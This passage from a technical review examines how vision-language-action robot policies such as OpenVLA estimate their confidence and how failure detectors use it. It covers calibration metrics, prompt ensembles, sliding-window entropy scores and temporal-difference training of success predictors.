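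The dependence between steps also affects which data are suitable for calibration. Held-out demonstrations are a poor choice, because a policy can predict a demonstrator's next movement with perfectly calibrated probabilities and still be overconfident after its own small errors take it off course. Calibrating on the policy's own rollouts addresses this problem, but the rollouts become outdated when a developer retrains the policy. They may also stop being representative once a monitor starts to interrupt the policy, because a person who takes over halfway leaves the robot in situations that unmonitored rollouts never contained.

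Many recent methods therefore treat a whole rollout as one sample. Conformal prediction can then limit the rate of false alarms over an entire rollout, provided that new rollouts resemble those used for calibration. The drawback is a smaller sample size, with Godwin's 202,906 steps reduced to 500 samples.

### The cost of collecting failures

Those 500 samples came from a simulator. Zollo and Zemel used 4,500 simulated attempts to compare three versions of OpenVLA on three sets of tasks, and they say that running the same study on physical robots would be prohibitively slow and expensive. If each attempt took two minutes, including resetting the objects, the physical study would take 150 hours of supervised operation. Simulation is faster but leaves out sensor noise, delays and worn parts, which may affect how well the model's confidence matches its success rate.

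Failures become harder to collect as robots improve. At the 96% success rate that DeepMind reported for sorting metal brackets, a developer would need about 2,500 attempts to collect 100 failures. After any change to the policy, those failures might no longer be representative.

Researchers collect failures on real robots. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues reused two existing datasets, one with 532 attempts and one with 780. Karli and colleagues recorded 629 attempts in a toy kitchen, where the robot lifted a carrot or put corn in a pot. Dropping a carrot does no harm, which is presumably part of why they chose it. Nobody wants to record hundreds of the failures that matter most to an operator, such as a broken glass or a crushed finger.

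One way around this is to use only successful attempts. Römer and colleagues set their alarm thresholds on a real robot with ten successes per task. Such a threshold can limit false alarms, but setting it this way doesn't measure how many failures will go undetected. Godwin suggests recording attempts under an operator's supervision and checking simulated failures against real observations, but has not tested either idea. Of the technical obstacles, this one has probably changed the least since 2025.

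### No answer in words and no rehearsal

Researchers can also measure a language model's confidence by asking it for a percentage. They can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "yes". Or they can ask the same question ten times and see how often the answers agree. Zollo and Zemel explain that these methods are hard to apply to VLAs because current VLAs do not reliably answer questions about their own actions, since they have been trained to output movements instead of text.

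Uncertainty methods that rely on repeated attempts are hard to use on a robot because the first attempt at a task, such as putting a bottle on a rack, changes the scene. The robot can generate ten action chunks from one image without moving, but these cover only the next second or so and do not show what happens when the gripper touches the bottle. A robot also has to signal a likely failure before it happens, whereas a language model's confidence can be measured after it finishes its answer.

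Standard uncertainty methods are easier to apply to robots that plan in language. KnowNo, a 2023 method, makes a planner ask for help when more than one next step remains plausible. But the planner chooses from a short list of named options, and Karli and colleagues argue that this approach does not carry over to VLAs, whose errors often build up over many small movements.

There are a few partial substitutes. Zollo and Zemel reword the instruction 20 times and average the resulting confidence, all before the robot moves. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues test several candidate actions in a simulator and carry out the most promising one. This requires an accurate simulator of the scene, which is easy to provide for LIBERO but very hard for a real kitchen. They suggest that a learned model of the world could replace the simulator but leave that for future work.

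### Competition on success rate

CalVLA shows why a developer might leave out an uncertainty method that works. On 100 test positions, it improved OpenVLA's AUROC for predicting failure from 0.45, slightly worse than chance, to 0.73. It also lowered the average success rate from 58% to 55%. The three training runs succeeded 58, 54 and 53 times, so the small loss could be due to chance. But developers compare models by success rate, and a model that fails three percentage points more often looks worse even if it predicts its failures much better.

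The conflict is avoidable, since the small linear detector in Godwin's experiment reached an AUROC of 0.64 without changing the policy. Zollo and Zemel also found that higher success went together with lower calibration error. However, they compared only variants of one model, and their finding doesn't help an operator predict which attempts will fail.

Publications from the leading developers fit this pattern. The announcement of Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) begins with the model's ability to perform new tasks and match specialized models. Google DeepMind comes closer to reporting on uncertainty. According to Parada, it introduced Gemini Robotics 2 alongside ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict if a task is possible and ask a person for help when uncertain. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* adds that the benchmark covers enforcing safety constraints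 and monitoring the surroundings.

The benchmark evaluates the reasoning model that directs the VLA. Such a model might sensibly prompt a person to choose between two glasses without any information about whether the VLA is about to drop one. Parada's announcement gives no calibration error or failure-detection score for the VLA. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), refers readers to a separate safety report for the evaluations of "uncertainty resolution". The card also forbids safety-critical uses such as healthcare and transportation, where an operator would most need a confidence estimate.

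### Is the area unexplored?

Several papers describe uncertainty in VLAs as new territory, but they don't all mean the same thing.

| Date | Source | What they describe as little explored |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Zollo and Zemel | Whether VLAs can reliably estimate how likely they are to succeed |
| October 2025 | Karli and colleagues | Introspection, meaning that a VLA detects when its predictions are unreliable |
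| March 2026 | Tang and colleagues | Uncertainty in VLAs in general |
| April 2026 | Francis-Meretzki and colleagues | Calibration in tasks with many steps, especially before the task is over |

Zollo and Zemel called their subject a "previously unexplored question", which seems to have been true of calibration. A month earlier, Gu and colleagues had released SAFE, which predicts a VLA's failures from its internal features. But SAFE was designed to separate failures from successes rather than to produce calibrated probabilities, and one of its two versions produces scores that are not probabilities.

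Karli and colleagues wrote that "little work has explored introspection in VLAs", which was fair in October 2025. They also called their study the first systematic evaluation of uncertainty-based introspection in VLAs, which is harder to accept because Zollo and Zemel had already tested confidence from token probabilities on thousands of simulated attempts. The new part of Karli and colleagues' study was predicting, at each step, whether the robot needs help.

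*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki et al., ICML 2026) describes calibration in such tasks as "mostly unexplored". The word "mostly" is needed because Zollo and Zemel had already measured calibration at 100 points during each task, although their main results concern the moment before the first action.

Uncertainty is an old subject in robotics as a whole. Zollo and Zemel cite *Probabilistic Robotics*, a 2005 textbook by Thrun, Burgard and Fox. It describes robots that maintain a probability distribution over their possible locations and update it with every sensor reading. They also cite PILCO, a method Deisenroth and Rasmussen published in 2011. PILCO learns a model of how actions change a robot's state and accounts for the model's uncertainty when improving the policy. In 2018 Chua and colleagues used ensembles of neural networks for a similar purpose,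 and in 2019 Pathak and colleagues had robots explore where the networks in such an ensemble disagreed.

The older methods avoided several obstacles that VLAs face because their networks were small enough to copy for an ensemble and predicted the robot's next state. A fraction of a second later, sensors showed whether the prediction was right, so every step provided a label. VLAs predict actions, which can't be checked this way. Tang and colleagues therefore describe ensembles and Bayesian methods as often impractical for large VLAs.

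Failure detectors for learned policies are a closer precedent. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues cite single-task detectors dating back to 2020. In 2024, Agia and colleagues presented a monitor that checks whether a policy's successive predictions are consistent with each other. In 2025, Xu and colleagues presented a detector that learns only from successful attempts. Both were designed for policies that, like π0, generate continuous actions from noise, so they addressed much of the same problem before most of the VLA papers appeared.

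By the end of 2026, uncertainty quantification can no longer be called "unexplored", even for VLAs. Godwin's short paper cites three failure detectors from May to August 2026 (SAFECAST, Hide-and-Seek and ActProbe), as well as work by Tang, Francis-Meretzki and their colleagues. In November, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues made the narrower and more defensible claim that estimating a robot policy's uncertainty in real time is still an open problem.

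## Confidence from the probabilities of action tokens

A short calculation turns the probabilities that a token-based VLA assigns to its action tokens into an estimate of uncertainty. Valle and colleagues found that the calculation added 13 milliseconds to OpenVLA's 363 milliseconds per prediction. For SpatialVLA, another token-based model, it added 153 milliseconds to 751.

### Four scores for one token

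Let p₁ be the probability of the most likely bin, p₂ that of the second most likely, and so on. Valle and colleagues adapted four scores from work on classifiers and language models. Each score rises as the model becomes less certain. The table applies them to two invented distributions. In the first, three bins have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. In the second, one bin has 0.60 and forty others have 0.01 each.

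| Score | Formula | Three bins | Forty-one bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token probability | 1 − p₁ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Margin between the top two | 1 − (p₁ − p₂) | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Gini score | 1 − Σ pᵢ² | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ | 1.30 bits | 3.10 bits |

The top-token score is the same for both distributions. The margin indicates more uncertainty for the first, where the runner-up token has substantial probability, while the Gini score and entropy are higher for the second, where the remaining probability is spread thinly over many tokens.

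None of the four scores depends on where the bins lie. If two neighboring bins have a probability of 0.5 each, the scores indicate uncertainty, although in the earlier example the choice between them changes the gripper's position by only 0.16 mm. The scores would be the same if the two bins were at opposite ends of the range, 4 cm apart.

The formula seems to matter less than the model and the task. Valle and colleagues had engineers rate the quality of 908 successful simulated runs and compared the ratings with each run's average scores. When OpenVLA picked up an object, all four scores correlated with poor quality at about 0.44 to 0.46. When it moved one object near another, all four correlations were slightly negative.

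### From seven tokens to one number

OpenVLA represents a movement with seven tokens. If their top probabilities are 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99, the mean is 0.86 and the product is 0.33. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) also lists scores based on the negative logarithm of each chosen token's probability, either averaged over the tokens or taken from the least likely one. Averaging the logarithms is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 0.85 here.

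The product is the probability that the model would choose exactly these seven bins if it sampled from its own predictions. A movement that differs by a single bin counts as a different outcome, so the product can be low even when every likely movement would work. OpenVLA completes most of its LIBERO tasks, but if the product were each movement's chance of success, a task of 100 such movements would succeed with probability about 10⁻⁴⁸.

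The mean summarizes how concentrated the model's predictions are for one movement. The way it is calculated doesn't make it a chance of success, though it looks more plausible as one. A developer can find out whether 86% of attempts with a score of 0.86 succeed only by running the robot and counting successes.

Zollo and Zemel use the mean token probability as their standard score. In an expanded version of their study, they compared it with three alternatives on four token-based models: OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA. The mean had an average ECE of 0.137, the geometric mean 0.145, the highest token probability 0.148 and the lowest 0.270. However, the lowest probability worked best for MolmoAct and the highest for UniVLA.

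UniVLA's low ECE is weak evidence for the score, however, because the highest token probability in a movement is nearly always close to 1. The ECE is therefore almost the same as the model's failure rate, which is only about 4% for UniVLA. For OpenVLA, which fails in 25% of attempts, the same score has an ECE of 0.251.

### Confidence before the first movement

In their original experiments, Zollo and Zemel tested OpenVLA and two quantized versions, which store the weights in 8 or 4 bits to save memory. They ran each model on LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Goal suites. Each suite has ten tasks with 50 starting positions per task, so each model completed 500 rollouts per suite. They recorded confidence from the first image, before the arm moved, because an early warning can prevent more accidents. To calculate ECE, they sorted the rollouts by confidence into 12 equal-sized groups.

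In the table, "original" is the mean token probability under the original instruction, and "reworded" is the average of that score over 20 rewordings of the instruction. The last column shows s(1 − s), the Brier score of always predicting the suite's success rate s.

| OpenVLA version and suite | Success | ECE, original | ECE, reworded | Brier, original | Brier, reworded | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
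| Full, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.052 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| Full, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| Full, Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.115 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| 8-bit, Spatial | 84.4% | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.138 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 8-bit, Object | 87.6% | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| 8-bit, Goal | 76.0% | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.205 | 0.194 | 0.182 |
| 4-bit, Spatial | 82.2% | 0.067 | 0.055 | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.146 |
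| 4-bit, Object | 85.0% | 0.091 | 0.066 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| 4-bit, Goal | 71.2% | 0.161 | 0.146 | 0.231 | 0.224 | 0.205 |

The original score has a worse Brier score than the constant in all nine rows. The reworded score beats the constant in three rows, by at most 0.001. The comparison slightly favors the constant because it uses the success rate of the test itself, but an operator could estimate that rate from earlier attempts. The token probabilities may still contain some information about individual attempts, but before recalibration, the average success rate is about as good an estimate of the probability of success, or a better one.

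### Success rate and calibration

Because higher success was linked to lower ECE, Zollo and Zemel concluded that developers can keep optimizing for success without sacrificing calibration and correct the remaining errors afterwards. Research on image classifiers had reached a similar conclusion.

Across the nine results, the correlation between failure rate and ECE is 0.95. Without the three results from Goal, the hardest of the three suites, it falls to about 0.55, which is weak evidence with only six points. The results are also not independent, since the three models are versions of the same network and attempted the same tasks.

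The way ECE is calculated also gives a reason to expect this link. If a model reports a confidence of about 0.9 whatever the task, its ECE shrinks as its success rate rises toward 90%, even though its confidence is no more informative. The expanded version tests this by replacing every confidence value with the average for that model and suite. The Brier scores generally changed little, so much of the apparent calibration came from the average level of confidence rather than differences between attempts. The negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident failures more heavily, changed more in several cases.

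The expanded study adds the LIBERO-10 suite and covers 22 combinations of model and suite. The link holds fairly well for OpenVLA and MolmoAct. OpenVLA succeeded in only 53% of attempts on LIBERO-10 and had an ECE of 0.381, by far the highest of the 22.

NORA and UniVLA are less consistent. NORA had an ECE of 0.065 on Goal with 88% success, but 0.210 on Object with 96%. UniVLA had an ECE of 0.162 on Spatial although it succeeded in 97% of attempts. With so few failures, nearly all of that calibration error must be underconfidence. A higher success rate therefore doesn't guarantee better calibration across different designs.

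### Averaging over 20 rewordings

For the prompt ensemble, Zollo and Zemel asked GPT-4o-mini for 20 ways to phrase each instruction. For example, "pick up the black bowl" became "lift the black bowl" or "grasp the black bowl". They ran OpenVLA on the first image with each phrasing and averaged the 20 confidence scores. The robot then carried out the task using only the original instruction, so the ensemble could not change the robot's success rate.

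On Spatial, ECE for the full model fell from 0.088 to 0.052. Across the nine combinations, it fell by more than 20% on average, with individual reductions of about 10% to 40%. The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood also improved in every case, usually by less. Two other requests to GPT-4o-mini, which produced more conservative rewordings, also lowered ECE. Larger ensembles generally worked better.

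The other models benefited much less. On Spatial, ECE fell by 7% for NORA and 3% for UniVLA, and rose by 1% for MolmoAct. These results cover only one suite per model, so they don't rule out larger gains on other suites, but they suggest that the original reductions depended partly on OpenVLA.

In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) independently tested the method on a version of OpenVLA-OFT that they describe as token-based. The ensemble had an ECE of only 0.036 before the robot moved, but after recalibration its scores clustered near the average success rate and did little to separate successes from failures. Each estimate took 713 milliseconds, compared with 65 for the ordinary token score. That delay hardly matters before a task begins, but it would be a serious problem if the robot had to repeat the calculation at every step.

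### When rewording changes what the robot does

Prompt ensembles rest on the idea that equivalent instructions are interchangeable, so that differences between them are noise. The wording tests by Watts and Cui suggest that a VLA can treat two equivalent instructions as quite different tasks. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether averaging can overcome this for OpenVLA on LIBERO Spatial in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. OpenVLA's developers had fine-tuned the model on only one phrasing per task.

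Zollo and Zemel combine only confidence scores, but Li and colleagues combined actions. At each step, they compared the actions that OpenVLA proposed for different phrasings of the instruction and carried out the medoid, the action closest to the rest. They ran 250 attempts under each condition.

| Source of OpenVLA's actions | Success |
|---|---|
| The training instruction | 85.6% |
| One rewording, kept for the whole attempt | 47.6% |
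| The medoid of three rewordings | 53.2% |
| The rewording with the highest token confidence at each step | 57.6% |
| The medoid of four random samples from one rewording | 58.0% |
| The medoid of the training instruction and three rewordings | 68.8% |

One of the researchers later judged that 78 of the 240 rewordings had changed the task, which could explain some of the failures. But the loss was similar when they counted only the rewordings judged equivalent.

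Li and colleagues explain the result by splitting each action's error into a bias caused by the wording and a random part. If the random parts are independent and equally large, averaging K actions gives

mean squared error = (average bias)² + (random variance) / K

Suppose every rewording shifts the gripper 1 cm to the left, and the random error has a standard deviation of 2 cm. One action has a mean squared error of 1 + 4 = 5 cm². Averaging four actions lowers it to 2 cm², and averaging 100 lowers it to 1.04 cm². Averaging more actions can't lower it below 1 cm², because they all have the same shift to the left.

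Similarly, averaging confidence scores over the 20 phrasings removes noise that differs between them, but not overconfidence that they all share. Zollo and Zemel attribute their gains to this noise reduction.

The average also includes confidence in movements that the robot won't make. Zollo and Zemel compared OpenVLA's first movement under the original instruction with its first movement under each rewording. The gripper command agreed more than 99% of the time, but all six motion values matched in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the suite. Most differences were small, averaging 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, but they may grow over an attempt, as the drop from 85.6% to 47.6% suggests.

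A more basic difficulty is that users don't know the training instruction. Suppose one user types the phrase that OpenVLA learned and another types an equivalent phrase that often makes it fail. GPT-4o-mini would probably generate similar rewordings for both, so the ensemble would report similar confidence, even though the success rates are about 86% for the first phrase and 48% for the second. Averaging over phrasings discards information about the phrasing that the robot will follow.

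The ordinary token score does not solve this problem either. When Li and colleagues had OpenVLA use whichever of four phrasings gave the highest confidence, it used the training instruction at 37% of steps, not far above the 25% expected by chance. A prompt ensemble is therefore reasonable when the robot acts on an instruction known to work, as in Zollo and Zemel's tests, but their results don't justify using it for any instruction a user might type.

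### Confidence during the task

A robot can learn more about a task by starting it. Zollo and Zemel measured OpenVLA's calibration at 100 points during each attempt, using the full and 8-bit models on all three suites. In all six combinations of model and suite, calibration improved sharply until about halfway, then leveled off or worsened, sometimes to roughly where it started. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed attempts also tended to be widest near the middle.

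The first image may reveal little about how hard the task will be, while later images show how the gripper and the object interact. Near the end, other action dimensions may become more important, which could explain why calibration worsens again. Smoothing the confidence score over five steps often improved the Brier score around mid-task, but did not always improve ECE.

An operator can't apply the halfway rule directly, because nobody knows during an attempt how long it will last. If a successful attempt takes 100 steps and a failed one runs to a 220-step limit, their halfway points are at steps 50 and 110. A monitor that checks both at step 50 makes a different comparison from the study's.

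Zollo and Zemel also sketched a monitor for the task of putting a wine bottle on a rack. It would stop the robot if confidence fell into the lowest tenth for that stage of the task while the gripper was touching an object or within a few inches of one. In one attempt, confidence dropped slightly below the threshold while the robot was gripping the round bottle, recovered, and fell again as the robot set the bottle down badly. In another, confidence started low and dropped sharply 40% of the way through, and the robot knocked the bottle over. In a third, confidence also started below the threshold but recovered, and the robot succeeded. Waiting until the gripper neared the bottle would have avoided a false alarm in that attempt.

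These are selected examples, and Zollo and Zemel also show cases where the rule fails. They did not build the part that detects nearby objects. The threshold also flags about a tenth of attempts at any given stage, regardless of how many will fail, whereas the full OpenVLA model failed in 24% of its Goal attempts.

### A separate correction for each dimension

The mean gives all seven tokens equal weight. But almost every demonstration opens or closes the gripper, while a 90° turn of the wrist may be rare, so a confidence of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in both dimensions. Zollo and Zemel compared the confidence in each dimension with the success rate of whole attempts. In the original study, ECE differed between dimensions by a factor of up to five, and no dimension was consistently the best or worst calibrated. In the expanded version, ECE differed by a factor of up to two.

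Platt scaling is a standard way to correct a confidence score c. In its usual form it fits two numbers, a and b, to past outcomes and calculates

corrected confidence = σ(a·c + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For example, if a = 4 and b = −2.6, a confidence of 0.86 becomes 0.70 and a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.45. When a is positive, the correction keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not change the AUROC.

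Zollo and Zemel's action-wise version fits a separate pair of numbers for each dimension and then averages the results:

corrected confidence = [σ(a₁·c₁ + b₁) + … + σ(a₇·c₇ + b₇)] / 7

This can change the order of attempts, because some dimensions now affect the average more than others. A large a₅ would make the fifth dimension count heavily, while a value of zero would give it no effect.

The experiments on Spatial and Goal used 1,000 random splits of the data, with 20% of the rollouts for fitting the corrections and the rest for testing. The separate corrections consistently gave a lower ECE than a single Platt correction and also outperformed temperature scaling. The original study reports improvements of over 20% in some cases, and the expanded version reports almost 20%. The corrections don't noticeably change the robot's actions or speed.

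Each fit used only about 100 rollouts. At OpenVLA's success rate on Spatial, those would include about 17 failures from which to learn 14 numbers. The method also requires each token to represent one dimension, so it cannot be applied directly to the compressed tokens of π0-FAST.

### Telling failures from successes

Zollo and Zemel's study is on the program of the machine learning conference ICML 2026, and the expanded version adds evidence from models outside the OpenVLA family. All of the experiments are still in simulation, and they measure the quality of the probabilities more directly than how well those probabilities distinguish upcoming failures from successes.

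Valle and colleagues tested whether token-based uncertainty scores, averaged over each run, could distinguish failed runs from successful ones. When SpatialVLA picked up objects, a failed run had a higher uncertainty score than a high-quality success in about 90% of pairs. For OpenVLA the figure was 47%, no better than guessing. OpenVLA succeeded in no more than 14% of attempts at any of the four tasks, so its result may reflect the policy's poor performance as well as a flaw in the score. SpatialVLA's scores were also close to chance when failures were compared with low-quality successes.

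Godwin's result for the unmodified OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 fits this pattern. The confidence of the least certain dimension had an AUROC of 0.45. On a separate set of 50 validation positions its AUROC was about 0.56, so this score is probably uninformative rather than systematically reversed.

To make these probabilities more informative, CalVLA pairs an image from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt at the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through. Training then minimizes

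loss = [max(0, 0.2 − confidence in the success + confidence in the failure)]²

If the successful attempt has a confidence of 0.86 and the other has 0.80, the loss is (0.2 − 0.06)², or about 0.02. The loss is zero once the successful attempt scores at least 0.2 higher. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, it trains the model to rank attempts, and a confidence of 0.86 need not mean an 86% chance of success.

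CalVLA's improvement on the test positions is encouraging, but in validation the trained model's advantage over the original score was only 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.23. The training can penalize good movements that happened to come before a failure, or make the model favor one of two equally good grasps. Godwin mentions both as possible reasons for the small drop in task success but did not test them.

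## Predicting the outcome of a whole task from step-by-step confidence

CalVLA retrains the policy to make its confidence more informative. Other methods leave the policy unchanged and improve how a monitor combines the hundreds of confidence values from an attempt. Tang and colleagues search those values for a few seconds of low confidence. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a small network that uses them to estimate the probability of success at every step.

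### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a robot fails at a task after 200 steps. Its entropy was 3 bits during the 20 consecutive steps when the gripper was slipping off a bottle, and 0.5 bits at every other step. The mean is (180 × 0.5 + 20 × 3) / 200 = 0.75 bits, which is lower than the mean for a successful attempt with a constant entropy of 0.8 bits.

Scoring each attempt by its most uncertain step ranks this pair correctly, but it fails when a successful attempt contains one harmless spike in uncertainty, perhaps because two grasps briefly looked equally good. The last column of the table shows such an attempt, with one step at 4 bits and the rest at 0.8.

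| Score, in bits | Failed attempt | Steady success | Success with one spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 200 steps | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Highest single step | 3.00 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Highest 20-step average | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Highest 100-step average | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The 20-step average gives the failed attempt the highest score because it responds only to sustained uncertainty. Longer windows gradually bring back the original problem. For a window of w steps, with w at least 20, the failed attempt scores 0.5 + 50/w, which drops below 0.8 once w exceeds 166.

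Real rollouts seem to behave similarly. Tang and colleagues found that the plain mean of OpenVLA's entropy did better than the highest single value, the average of the top 5%, and a smooth approximation of the maximum.

### Sliding windows and reversals

Let H(t, d) be the entropy of action dimension d at step t, and e(t) its average over the seven dimensions. The basic score of Tang and colleagues is the highest average over any w consecutive steps:

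score = max over t of [e(t) + e(t + 1) + … + e(t + w − 1)] / w

The method then adds information about the motion. A robot that is about to fail often hesitates or shakes, so uncertainty may matter more when the commanded movement keeps changing direction. Each dimension's entropy gets a weight of α if the command has changed sign since the previous step, and 1 − α otherwise. With α = 0.9, uncertainty during a reversal counts nine times as much as during steady motion. The rule uses the model's commands instead of sensor readings, so sensor noise does not directly trigger it. But it ignores the size of the movement, so a switch from 0.1 mm left to 0.1 mm right counts as much as a full swing.

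The last addition is a weight β(d) for each action dimension, since a small error in height may ruin a grasp that would survive a small error in rotation. The full score is

score = max over t of (1/w) · Σₖ Σ_d β(d) · α(k, d) · H(k, d), with k from t to t + w − 1

where α(k, d) is the reversal weight. The method has nine numbers to set: w, α and the seven values of β. Tang and colleagues choose them by Bayesian optimization, a search that uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next. It looks for the highest AUROC on half of the rollouts, and the other half serves as the test. The search takes less than five minutes on an RTX 4090, and the score adds almost nothing to the time per step.

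The evaluation used 500 OpenVLA rollouts on each of four LIBERO suites. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed from successful rollouts in the test half.

| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Reversal weighting only | 0.847 | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.508 |
| Sliding window only | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Window and reversals | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
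| Window, reversals and learned weights | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

The window accounts for most of the improvement. Reversal weighting adds little, except on LIBERO-10. The learned weights raise the AUROC from 0.738 to 0.838 on LIBERO-10 but lower it on Goal.

The learned weights look worse when the score is used to make a yes-or-no prediction. Tang and colleagues chose a threshold on the training half and measured accuracy on the test half. The learned weights reduced accuracy from 95% to 94% on Spatial, from 77% to 69% on Object and from 84% to 81% on Goal. OpenVLA succeeded in 68% of its Object attempts, so always predicting success would have been almost as accurate there.

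The learned values also cast doubt on the idea behind the reversal weighting. The best α found was 0.95 on Spatial and LIBERO-10, which makes reversals count 19 times as much as steady motion, but 0.05 on Object and Goal, which makes them count one-nineteenth as much. These values are the limits of the search range, so more extreme settings might have scored better. The gripper received the maximum weight in all four suites, which makes sense if many failures begin with a bad grasp.

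To check for overfitting, Tang and colleagues applied the settings learned on Spatial to the other suites without further tuning. The AUROC was 0.780 on Object, 0.819 on Goal and 0.715 on LIBERO-10. All three are far better than mean entropy, but the simpler score without learned weights reached 0.772, 0.841 and 0.738. This supports the sliding window more than the learned weights. A developer should probably tune the weights separately for each set of tasks or leave them out.

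Window length also needs tuning. On LIBERO-10, results leveled off with windows of 50 to 90 steps, or about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, which applies windows to a policy's internal features, found that 4 steps worked best for OpenVLA and 8 for π0.

### Scoring a finished attempt

All the scores in the LIBERO table come from finished rollouts, which makes predicting the outcome easier than it would be for a monitor on a working robot. LIBERO stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed rollout continues until time runs out, after 520 steps on LIBERO-10. Failed rollouts therefore contain more windows and more chances for a high maximum. Suppose every 50-step window has a 10% chance of exceeding some threshold, whatever the outcome. A rollout that succeeds after 250 steps has five separate windows and a 41% chance of exceeding the threshold at least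 once, while one that fails after 500 steps has ten windows and a 65% chance. Tang and colleagues describe no correction for length, and their mean-entropy baseline doesn't get this advantage.

The length of an attempt can by itself predict failure almost perfectly if successful attempts end as soon as they succeed. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) showed this on 816 new attempts by a GR00T policy, using a "detector" that simply raised an alarm after a set number of steps. Its balanced accuracy was 0.965 when successful attempts stopped at success, but 0.500, which is chance level, when all attempts ran for the same time. On another robot task, PushT, this kind of detector reached 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER, a published failure detector.

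Elapsed time is a legitimate predictor of failure, since a robot that has spent twice as long as usual on a bottle is probably in trouble, but it can't provide an early warning. One fair test of step-by-step confidence is to compare only the attempts still running at a given step, such as step 100, so that elapsed time is the same for all of them.

Differences between tasks can also inflate the results. OpenVLA's success rate on the ten LIBERO-10 tasks ranged from 22% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting cream cheese and butter in a basket. Ranking the 500 attempts only by how often their task failed would give an AUROC of about 0.69, roughly what the sliding window achieves alone. The full method does better, so it presumably also detects something about individual attempts.

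A correct warning may still come too late to save the attempt. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restarted failed simulations from saved checkpoints. Only 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures had any checkpoint from which the policy had a good chance of success if left to continue.

### A probability of success at every step

A sliding-window score can rank attempts, but a score of 0.96 bits doesn't tell an operator how likely the robot is to succeed. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues start from that probability. Let h(t) be everything observed up to step t, f(h(t)) a forecast of success based on it, and Y the final outcome, 1 or 0. Their sequential Brier score is the ordinary Brier score calculated at one step of the task:

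BS(f, t) = E[(f(h(t)) − Y)²]

where E is the average over rollouts. Zollo and Zemel had already measured calibration stage by stage, but Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use the score to train a predictor as well.

Suppose the robot is closing its gripper around a bottle, and 70% of attempts with exactly this history end in success. The expected score of a forecast f is

0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f² = (f − 0.7)² + 0.21

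The first term is zero only when f = 0.7, so the best possible forecast is the true probability of success given the history. For any probability p, the same algebra gives (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term, which is 0.21 here, is uncertainty that no forecast can remove at this point in the task.

That part shrinks as the robot learns more during an attempt. Suppose the gripper gets a firm grip in 60% of attempts, of which 90% succeed, and a loose grip in the other 40%, of which 40% succeed. The overall probability of success is still 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7, but a forecaster who can see the grip has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15 instead of 0.21. A good predictor should therefore improve over the course of an attempt.

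In reinforcement learning, a policy's value function is the expected total reward from a given point onward. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the expected reward in the example is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is the probability of success. A perfectly calibrated forecast of success is therefore the same as the value function, so researchers can use decades of work on estimating value functions to calibrate a robot's confidence. The value depends on the policy as well as the scene, so a developer who updates the policy also has to update the predictor.

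### Training each step on the next

Training a predictor with the final outcome as the label for every step mislabels some steps. For example, a firm grip is labeled a failure if the robot later drops the object by bad luck. These errors average out with enough rollouts, but robot datasets are small.

Temporal-difference learning relies on the fact that the forecast at one step should equal the average forecast at the next. In the example, the forecast before the grip is 0.7, and the forecasts after it are 0.9 or 0.4, which average 0.7 across attempts. The step before a firm grip can therefore use 0.9 as its training target, whatever happens later in that attempt. This target is less noisy than a single outcome because it summarizes many attempts with a firm grip. However, an error in the later forecast spreads to the earlier one.

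For a rollout that ends at step T, the network minimizes

loss = Σ [f(h(t)) − f′(h(t + 1))]² + [f(h(T)) − Y]², with t from 1 to T − 1

Here f′ is a copy of the network that takes on the latest weights only occasionally, so the targets don't shift with every small adjustment to the network. Only the prediction at the last step is trained directly on the outcome.

For example, a successful attempt might have three steps, with a forecast of 0.5 at each. For simplicity, we assume that every round of training moves each forecast halfway to its target and then updates the copy.

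| Training round | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

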